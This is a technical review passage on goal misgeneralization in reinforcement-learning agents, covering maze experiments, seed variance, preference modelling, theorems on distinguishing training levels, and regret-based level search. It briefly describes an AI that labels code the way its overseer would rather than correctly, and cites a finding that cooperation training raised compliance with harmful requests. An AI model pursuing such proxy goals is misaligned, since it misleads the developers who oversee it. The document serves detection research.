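*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a rerun of the original code in which the agent often couldn't see the red line. The program shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes. The original 89% is well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks.

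They built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stay visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels per pair of objects and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one 96, so agents that had lost their skill were easy to spot.

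The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain why green and red lines had such different effects, since neither is yellow.

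The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is simply red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking at the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and training rewards both equally. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
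|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so when offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to choose by colour. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both, so their shapes can affect its choice. The pattern is reversed for an agent that relies on the red channel, which can see the red line but not the green one.

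The original backgrounds were textured, and their colours were spread unevenly over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines had produced different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the difference largely disappeared. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

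If the channel fully explains the agents' preferences, agents that choose the green line over the red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a correlation of about 0.75. That is substantial but lower than the researchers expected.

Some of the rest comes from agents that also learned something about shape. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that responded only to the green channel would not have detected the red line, so it would not have preferred it to the gem. The researchers suggest that Agent-8894 favored green but favored lines more.

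Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. The researchers have no explanation for this. The yellow line also appears in the green channel, where no goal had appeared in training. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that rewards for reaching red lines did little to shape the network's response to a green object, so that response could depend largely on the network's random starting weights. This would also fit Agent-1983, which trained on red lines but capably pursued a blue line over a green one.

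"Go to whatever is bright in the green channel" describes many of the yellow-line agents better than "go to yellow things" or "go to lines". This rule works equally well as an objective and as a trigger, so the study doesn't favour either description. But it shows that the names observers give to objectives can mislead. "Colour" and "shape" seemed to be the only two options because people see the yellow line as a single colour, while the network receives it as separate colour channels.

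### The same training with another seed

The agents within each group differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determined each network's starting weights and training levels. Langosco and colleagues had reported that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. That is compatible with the later results, because most agents choose the gem over a red line, and the differences between seeds became obvious only when the line was green.

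This bears on the dispute over whether training is path-dependent or finds much the same simple policy every time. On a black background, the red and green channels are about equally good for finding a yellow line, so a bias towards simplicity barely favours either one and chance can decide which the agent uses. Agents agreed more when textured backgrounds made the channels unequal. These results are consistent with both views. The experiment shows that the random seed matters when policies are nearly tied, but it doesn't show that early accidents in training can outweigh a real difference in simplicity.

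Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its full skill. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were visible in only one channel. With 22 measurements per agent, some outliers are bound to appear. However, testing on 1,000 levels leaves a sampling error of at most 1.6 percentage points in each preference, which is too small to explain Agent-439's result.

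Its rate of 1 in 512 is much less certain, because a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the rate is 1 in 500, a developer would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing one case. That would take 1,000 hours of processor time in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original.

Similar differences appear in other kinds of models. A training task is *underspecified* when many different solutions fit it equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), language models that differed only in their random seed varied substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts.

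More recently, in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. On new recordings of the kind used in training, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points. A developer who chose the model with the best score on the familiar kind of recordings would have chosen the one with the worst score on the different collection. All six runs started from identical weights, so random starting weights can't be the cause. Most of the variation in how unequally the models performed across ethnic groups remained after the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The order of the training data is the most likely remaining source.

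Comparing more runs can also be reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, and the only two outliers had both shown sudden spikes in training loss, which a developer could have noticed without any new tests. But on two of the benchmarks, agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmarks also weren't designed to separate a proxy from an intended goal, so stable scores on them are little evidence of which one a model would pursue.

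A developer who deploys one network can test that network, and the test is valid even if a different seed would have produced a different agent. But a clean result doesn't show that a retrained network would pass, even one trained on the same data with the same code. For the same reason, the developer can't rely on tests that someone else ran on a separately trained copy.

### Ranking 24 objects

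Brown and Young varied the training instead of the seed. Their agents navigated 8×8 mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Brown and Young then trained copies of each on a second goal, producing another 96 agents. They added 190 more whose training included distractors, objects that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

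In training, an agent never had to choose between two rewarded objects. The tests put two objects in each maze, drawn from 24 combinations of colour and shape, some of them new to the agents. This gave 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each held-out pair. Averaged over all the agents, the predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, leaving out near-ties, so the agents were more consistent than training required.

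The scores varied more with individual features than with whole objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which is the opposite of what the yellow-gem maze seemed to show. But Brown and Young drew each square at 16×16 pixels, whereas an object in the original maze could shrink to between one and four pixels, which leaves little shape to recognize.

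Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. This makes sense under the policy-gradient update, because no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training limited what the agent learned about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. It already went to red things, so it could reach the new goal without learning much about the goal's shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already has one reliable signal for food learns little about a second signal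 that accompanies it.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them.

The ten numbers, w, first have to give every object a value. Each object has a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. Its value is

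v = φ · Sw

where S, the saliency matrix, is a 10×10 table. It controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The simulation then trains this agent by increasing

J = p + τ·h(p)

The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so the second term stops the agent from becoming completely certain, and τ sets how strongly. Each of the 100 steps in a training stage changes the ten numbers by

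Δw = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) also slowed learning in the two-weight example. The changes shrink to zero as v approaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced. If there is a distractor, the update also lowers the value of its features.

The method predicts a choice between objects a and b by setting the probabilities of reaching a, b and neither proportional to e^(v_a), e^(v_b) and 1.

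A small example with invented numbers reproduces the blocking effect. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, there is no spillover, every feature starts at a value of 0, and updates stop when an object's total value reaches 2. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When training switches to red crosses, these objects already have a value of 1 because they are red. The two features split the remaining 1 equally, so red rises to 1.5 and cross reaches 0.5. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 1. Diamond keeps its value of 1, so if this agent has to choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, it picks the diamond about 62% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded crosses.

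The real S is more complicated than this, and the researchers had to estimate it. They simulated each agent's training, compared the predicted choices with the agent's real ones, and adjusted S, τ and the common starting value to reduce the difference. Together these make up 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. In the fitted model, training on a black cross raises the value of crosses nearly seven times as much as it raises the value of black things.

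Brown and Young measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. They compared the method with a version that treats all stages of training as simultaneous, a version that looks only at the last stage, and a guess that all three outcomes are equally likely:

| Fitted on → tested on | Full method | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal guess |
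|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents → the same agents | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Three-quarters of training histories → the rest | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One-stage training → two-stage training | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No distractors → distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The last two rows matter most for prediction, since the method wasn't fitted to any agents with those kinds of training. Its error was still 51% lower than that of an equal guess for two-stage training, and 58% lower for training with distractors. For the agents used to fit it, the method correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They don't give these percentages for two-stage training or training with distractors.

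Ignoring the earlier stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse. This only partly supports shard theory's claim that training is path-dependent. What an agent learned early does persist and affect later learning, but for most of these agents, what they trained on mattered more than the order in which they trained on it.

### One ranking or many pulls

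The agents' stable ranking of 24 objects, with one score per object, comes close to fitting the single-objective description but does not fully fit it. Training rewarded these agents for reaching one particular object at a time, and an agent whose only objective was to reach red crosses would have no reason to prefer a green cross to a green ring. These agents did have such preferences, and Brown and Young could predict them fairly well by adding separate values for colours and shapes.

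That sum is easy to read as a set of heuristics, such as "move towards crosses" and "move towards red", each active when its feature is on the screen. These heuristics would also produce a consistent ranking, because the total attraction of each object would be fixed. We therefore can't use the 89.73% figure to choose between the descriptions. The sum is also only approximate. Fitting each agent with its own feature values gives an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when each agent has a separate value for every object. Some objects evidently attract an agent more or less than their colour and shape would suggest.

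The design also left out the contexts that mattered for the cheese-seeking mouse. Each preference was averaged over 100 random mazes, so an agent that chose the cross when it was near and the ring when the cross was far would appear to have a moderate preference. Splitting the same episodes by the straight-line distance to each object, with path length held fixed, would repeat the test from the cheese mazes without training new agents.

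### What a forecast needs

A developer could run this simulation before training starts, compare several training plans and drop the one that seems likely to leave an unwanted preference. None of the other methods so far gives a warning that early. But the warning depends on S, which comes from the choices of similar agents in mazes with two objects, where different goals lead to different results. Someone still has to test those agents on shifted levels first, although the good results on two-stage training mean that tests on simpler agents can be enough, which could save a lot of work. Some goals also can't be told apart on training levels by any method.

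Someone also has to list the features. For CoinRun, the list would have to include both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and the data would have to come from agents that had played levels where the two were apart. A developer who had thought of that could just move the coin to test the agent. A list can also look complete and still omit a feature, as "yellow" and "line" omitted the colour channels for the yellow-line agents. Brown and Young avoided this problem by using red, blue and green objects that each appear in only one channel.

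They also used just one seed per agent. The method uses only the training history, so it makes the same prediction for two agents with the same history but different seeds. It could describe the typical agent well and still miss an outlier like Agent-439.

With language models, researchers face a similar choice between reasoning about a training plan and looking at what happened to other models. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Training on examples of cooperation, for instance, had the unwelcome side effect of making the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

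Running the same training on the other models gave the best forecast of these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual changes. Prompting a model to show the trait and measuring what else changed reached 0.58 without any training. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the descriptions and test questions but not the results, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalization remains hard to predict. They ran each training setup only once, so some of the apparent differences between models may be due to different random seeds.

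## What the training levels alone can reveal

Brown and Young fitted their forecasts to tests in which agents chose between two goals. A developer may have only the levels the agent trained on. How much the developer can learn from those levels depends mainly on how many are distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also quantify the shortfall. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest possible intended reward. Other policies that are equally good for the proxy may lose nothing. For example, in an open room with cheese partway to the corner, one shortest route to the corner can pass through the cheese while another misses it, and training penalizes the mouse only if it takes the route that misses the cheese.

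"Non-distinguishing" also describes only what the reward can correct, and someone who watches the agent can sometimes see more. Suppose the cheese lies in the only corridor to the corner, and the episode continues after the mouse eats it. A mouse that takes the quickest way to the corner also gets the cheese as quickly as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing and the reward can't discourage corner-seeking. But if the mouse stops at the cheese, an observer can tell that it isn't heading for the corner.

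### How a proxy policy passes as near-optimal

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it stops at some policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best, with the total reward in each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They first prove that if the share α of training levels that are distinguishing is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere.

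The proof constructs this policy. In non-distinguishing levels it earns as much as the best policy, by definition. In each of the others it can lose at most 1, so

V(proxy policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α ≥ V(best policy) − ε

If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average. If a share β of the levels are C-distinguishing after a shift, it loses more than βC on average, which is more than 0.76 when β = 0.95 and C = 0.8.

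The theorem shows only that training could stop at such a policy, but in the experiments it often did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a fixed mix of levels in three grid games. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze and their version of Keys and Chests, the agents misgeneralized when fewer than about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the dish was the proxy, 1% was enough to prevent the failure.

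A policy that fails in nearly 10% of levels can lose a lot of reward, so a loose tolerance probably isn't the whole explanation. Poor exploration may also contribute, as it did in the two-weight example.

### When no training level is distinguishing

If α is zero, the theorem holds even for perfect training, because the proxy policy loses nothing. Watching the agent may not help either. The probability that a policy π produces a given trajectory τ from a given starting state is

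p(τ | π) = Π π(a_t | s_t) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), multiplied over the steps t

The probability of a trajectory depends on the policy's action probabilities and on how the game responds to each action, which is the same for every policy. If two policies give the same action probabilities in every situation that arises in training, each training trajectory has the same probability under both. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with even odds between the two policies still has even odds after watching a million training levels.

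This argument doesn't require either policy to have a goal. One could have a single objective and the other a set of context-triggered heuristics, and we still couldn't distinguish them by their behaviour in training.

Exact equality is a strict condition, though. The two-weight agent and a pure right-runner had slightly different action probabilities even on ordinary training frames.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result. Their subject is how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check, but one of their lemmas covers goals in general. It has three assumptions:

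- The intended goal and some other goal have exactly the same best policies under every training condition.
- Under some other condition, every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly on the intended one.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training. For all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

According to the lemma, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. To prove it, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is optimal for the other goal under all conditions. In training, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal, so nothing prevents the training method from producing it.

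The "impossibility" therefore applies only to a guarantee. The example for honesty is an AI that labels code as correct or incorrect, with feedback from a human engineer. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same best policies in training. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn to predict them, the result is worse, because every agent that is optimal in training must reproduce those mistakes.

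The lemma depends mainly on the indifference assumption, which doesn't describe CoinRun well. The CoinRun agents ran right consistently across several random seeds, so training evidently favoured some of the policies that earned full reward over others, but it favoured the wrong ones. The lemma wouldn't apply to a method that reliably favoured the right ones, but its designer would need some reason other than the training reward to expect it to do so. Friedl and colleagues also limit their main claim to training strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that read the network directly.

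The other goal can also be hard to name. In the 5×5 maze, it would have to be something like "head for the corner, then take any nearby cheese", which few developers would have thought to write down in advance.

### Averages and individual levels

A generator less uniform than CoinRun's will sometimes produce a distinguishing level by accident. If a share p of levels are distinguishing, the chance that n random levels include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, a developer needs

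n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

levels, which is roughly 3/p.

The average score is much less sensitive. Suppose an agent would normally get the reward in 95% of levels, and its score falls by the full amount the theorem allows. The last column below shows how many levels it takes for this fall to equal two standard errors of the average:

| Distinguishing levels | Levels for a 95% chance of meeting one | Largest fall in average score | Levels needed to notice the fall |
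|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.001 | 190,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.0001 | 19 million |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume the developer already knows what the score would have been without the problem. Records of individual levels contain evidence that is lost in the average.

The developer still has to find that evidence among the ordinary failures. An agent that fails 5% of the time for ordinary reasons will fail about 1,500 times in 30,000 levels, and at the lowest rate in the table, distinguishing levels will add only about three more failures. Recording how each episode ended would help, because most ordinary failures in CoinRun should be deaths, whereas an agent that runs past the coin survives until time runs out. The developer could filter for episodes in which the agent survived but earned nothing, without suspecting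 the coin, although the results would also include agents that got stuck.

A developer can also meet a distinguishing level without seeing a failure. The 5×5 mouse fetched the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose. If 1% of levels are distinguishing and the agent fails in only 28.6% of those, the developer needs about 1,050 levels instead of 299. The reward must also be right in these rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong there. A record would then show a success where there was a failure.

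Even so, the method works in more cases than one might expect. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, the agent still misgeneralized under ordinary training when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. Before any distribution shift, a developer who looked through a few hundred training mazes would probably have found one where the mouse had gone to the corner and left the cheese uneaten somewhere else.

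If none of 100,000 random levels from the generator is distinguishing, the true share of such levels is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. The developer then knows that training has had almost no chance to correct a proxy, but not whether the agent has learned one.

### Auditing the level generator

A level generator is a program, so a developer can read it and list everything that is always true when the agent gets its reward. For the CoinRun experiment, the list would include that the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and that the agent comes from the left. This information was available before training began, as was the fixed position of the goal in DistShift, which Marton used as a test case.

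The other constant features make it hard to choose what to test. The coin also looks much the same in every level, there is never more than one, and the episode always ends when the agent touches it. With 20 such features, there are 190 pairs to change and more than a million possible combinations in all. Testing the 20 single changes is feasible, but the developer also has to decide what to change each feature to, and most of the changes will never matter in deployment.

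The coin's constant position would probably have stood out, since the agent's whole task is to get there. Other constants would have been much harder to spot. For the agents trained on red lines, the relevant one may have been that no goal had ever appeared in the green colour channel. An auditor could in principle have written that down, but countless other things never appeared either, and this one seems obvious only in hindsight.

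A list of constants can also miss features that vary too little. The cheese in the 5×5 maze had 25 possible positions, so it wouldn't have been on the list. An auditor would have had to compare the range of positions in training with the range the maze allows. Some misleading correlations also come from outside the generator. The T-maze agent created one through the routes it took, and a developer would have had to examine the recorded episodes as well as the program to find it.

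An audit of the training levels shows which features the training reward could not have taught the agent to ignore, but not which of them the network uses.

### Measuring complexity during training

A developer who has the network's weights can also measure how complicated its policy is. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, do this with the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It describes how regret, the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward, grows as the weights move away from their trained values. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that add less than ε to the regret. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small ε

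V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient.

For example, a network might have two weights, where the first adds w₁² to the regret and the second has no effect. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the region of acceptable weights becomes 10 times smaller, so λ is ½. If both weights matter and the added regret is w₁² + w₂², the region becomes 100 times smaller and λ is 1. A policy that needs more of its weights to have precise values has a higher λ and counts as more complex.

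Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Elliott and colleagues estimate it. They start from the trained weights and take a long random walk that is biased towards low regret and back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in regret along the walk multiplied by a constant, which is 1,000 in the paper's November 2026 revision.

Their agent is a mouse in an open room of 11×11 squares. In the main runs, the cheese appeared in a random square in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Across 25 networks that differed only in their random seed, training typically went through three phases:

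| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ | Average rise in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 0.028 |
| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.17 | 0.126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.69 | 0.329 |

At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimate rose quickly. Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relation between the two and rejected it (p ≈ 0.0001), so the estimate isn't just regret on another scale.

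Phase 2 also bears on the choice between one objective and several heuristics. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at a and the corner at b, with a discount of 0.98 per step. Eating the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse can have only one. When the cheese is on its path, one square before the corner, the mouse takes it, so b must be less than a/0.98, or 1.02a. When the corner is 19 steps away and the cheese is one step to the mouse's right, it leaves the cheese and goes to the corner. That requires b to be more than a/0.98¹⁸, or 1.44a, so no fixed values of a and b fit both choices.

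No fixed values satisfy both conditions. A habit of steering towards cheese, but only by moving up or left, explains both choices. A single objective is still possible if the mouse ignores that the cheese ends the episode, because it could then value the corner far more than the cheese and treat the cheese as a bonus. Real networks also match this description only approximately, since the researchers assigned a network to a phase if its policy was reasonably close to the ideal one.

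### Why a simple proxy can win

The theory behind the coefficient suggests why a corner-seeking policy can last. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After n trajectories, this learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where G is regret. A simple policy with higher regret therefore beats a complex policy with lower regret until n / log n reaches Δλ/ΔG, the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

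This connects to the theorem about rare levels because a policy that pursues the proxy has at most α more regret than the best policy. Suppose the cheese-seeking policy is more complex by Δλ = 100, an invented figure. If 10% of levels are distinguishing, the learner needs at least 9,100 trajectories before it prefers cheese-seeking. At 1% it needs at least 117,000, and at 0.01% at least 16.6 million. If no levels are distinguishing, ΔG is zero and no amount of data is enough.

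These numbers can't be used to estimate how much training a network needs, because the networks learned by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues describe its relation to the Bayesian learner as an open problem. Their experiments do support the theory's prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

### Measuring where the scores agree

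For a developer who has only non-distinguishing levels, the most relevant test is whether the coefficient changes when the policy changes but the scores don't. When the cheese is in the corner, the policies of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the coefficient for networks trained on the mixed levels, using only levels with the cheese in the corner.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reports that the coefficient averaged 102.54 in phase 2 and 245.72 in phase 3 across 23 networks, and concludes that it detects the transition. But the standard deviations were about 34 and 149, so a phase 3 network one standard deviation below average would score about 97, below the phase 2 average. The averages differ clearly, but a developer with a single network couldn't rely on its estimate.

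The November revision is worded more cautiously. Its conclusion omits the claim, and an appendix describes the transition as "frequently visible" through a spike in the estimate or a rapid change in its slope. According to the same appendix, the estimates vary much more within and between runs than they do on the full mix of levels.

This kind of signal is compatible with the argument that two policies that act identically can't be told apart by their behaviour. The random walk changes the weights, so it tests many slightly different policies in the same levels, and two networks that act alike can respond differently to the same change in weights.

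It would still be a poor warning for the CoinRun developer. The networks in this test were trained with cheese all over the room, and only the measurement was limited to levels with cheese in the corner. If the cheese were always in the corner during training, nothing would push the mouse into phase 3, so there would be no transition to detect and no higher estimate for comparison. In the mixed training, where the transition did occur, regret was already visible in phase 2, and a record of the levels in which the mouse missed the cheese would have revealed the problem with less work.

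## Searching for revealing levels before deployment

A developer who can build new levels can search for ones where the agent's regret is high, meaning that another policy would do much better there. The developer then doesn't have to wait for the generator to produce a distinguishing level by accident. A program can run this search without knowing which proxy the agent follows, or whether it follows one.

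*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) turned this idea into a training method in which one program picks high-regret levels for the agent to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed using the method to remedy goal misgeneralization and proved a guarantee for it.

### The minimax-regret guarantee

The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

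Ordinary training raises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any mix of the levels that the developer's program can build, and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mix. In effect, an opponent picks the worst mix for each policy, and training looks for the policy that suffers least.

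Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that this policy's average reward in deployment is then within ε of the best. The proof is short:

G(π; deployment) ≤ max G(π; Λ) ≤ min max G + ε = ε

The first inequality holds because the opponent could have chosen the deployment mix. The second restates the assumption about training. The last step holds because a policy that sees the whole level can play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, because by the first theorem it can produce a policy that loses far more than ε after the shift.

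The proof doesn't refer to goals, so the guarantee holds whether the network has one objective or a bundle of heuristics. It does require that the program's search space include the levels met in deployment, and that the reward be correct in them. If a faulty reward function rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, corner-seeking would have no regret and the search would not flag it.

The guarantee also depends on the policy seeing the whole level. The CoinRun agent sees one frame at a time, and if a coin could be out of view on either side, no policy can always choose the right direction, so some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can then stall. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the opponent picks only levels where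 no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve on others. The paper's refined objective lets the agent continue learning.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried searching for the levels with the lowest reward in their cheese-in-the-corner maze, and mostly found mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These impossible mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents played badly even on ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, because no policy could do better there.

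### Replaying levels and editing them

Nobody can check every mix of levels, so practical methods keep a store of promising levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods, each with a store of 4,096.

The replay method alternates between two steps. In one, it draws a batch of new levels from the generator, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret on each. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels, mostly those with the highest regret, and updates their regret estimates. Levels with low regret drop out of the store.

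The editing method, ACCEL, also makes a randomly edited copy of a stored level after training on it, and stores the copy if its regret is high. In the main experiments, each copy got 12 small edits, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting square. The edits never moved the cheese, so editing could produce more distinguishing levels from an existing one but could not create the first.

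Both methods need an estimate of regret. In one set of runs, the experimenters calculated it exactly with a program that solved each level. If the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount is 0.999 per step, the best possible reward is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, so a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of about 0.98. In the other runs, they replaced the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in that level, so they didn't need a solver.

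The results depended on how rare the distinguishing levels were. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, ordinary training avoided the failure when about 10% of levels were distinguishing ones. Both search methods avoided it at 1%, and some versions did so at lower rates. Editing with exact regret was the most reliable combination, avoiding the failure in all three games at every positive rate tested, down to one level in 100,000.

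That last result is striking because such a run includes so few distinguishing levels. In the two cheese games, training used about 6,100 batches of 256 levels, and the editing method drew about as many new batches. Of those roughly 1.6 million new levels, only about 16 would have been distinguishing. Copying them evidently made up for their rarity. In the game with the dish, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less at the lowest rates than most search methods did in 200 million.

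In the game with the dish, the researchers had drawn the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in one. When they drew the dish in only one, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low rates. The extra channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail but made little difference to the search methods.

If no training level is distinguishing, neither replay nor edits that leave the cheese in place can help. The researchers therefore tried a version in which the last edit put the cheese in a random place. It filled the store with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none. This result is less impressive because nearly every maze with randomly placed cheese is distinguishing, so the person who wrote the edit had already done most of the search.

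### When the regret estimate is wrong

The editing method did worse than ordinary training in the grid-world version of Keys and Chests when it estimated regret from the agent's own best reward. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, and an agent that hoards keys seldom opens the chests quickly by chance. Its best past reward is low, so the estimated regret is also low and the search discards the most useful levels. The exact calculation avoids this by comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests, but few real tasks have a solver that can do this.

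The same weakness affects the mazes. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its best reward there is zero, and so is its estimated regret. The estimate works only if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese, and a mouse that seeks only the corner will do that only by accident. So this kind of search is better at exposing a mixture of habits, such as seeking the cheese on some attempts and the corner on others, than a purely wrong objective, although the latter is more alarming.

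Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, compared two standard regret estimates with how often an agent solved each of 2,500 levels in a robot-navigation task. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to compute it.

One of those estimates averages how much better things went than the critic had predicted. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) called it highly biased because the prediction depends on the agent's current policy. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out that a hard level usually goes worse than expected, not better. Their example is a maze where a locked door blocks the only path, so the agent must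 fetch a key first. Such mazes are rare among randomly generated ones, and an agent that has never needed a key will seldom solve one by luck. Their own estimate instead uses places where the critic's prediction was high and later fell.

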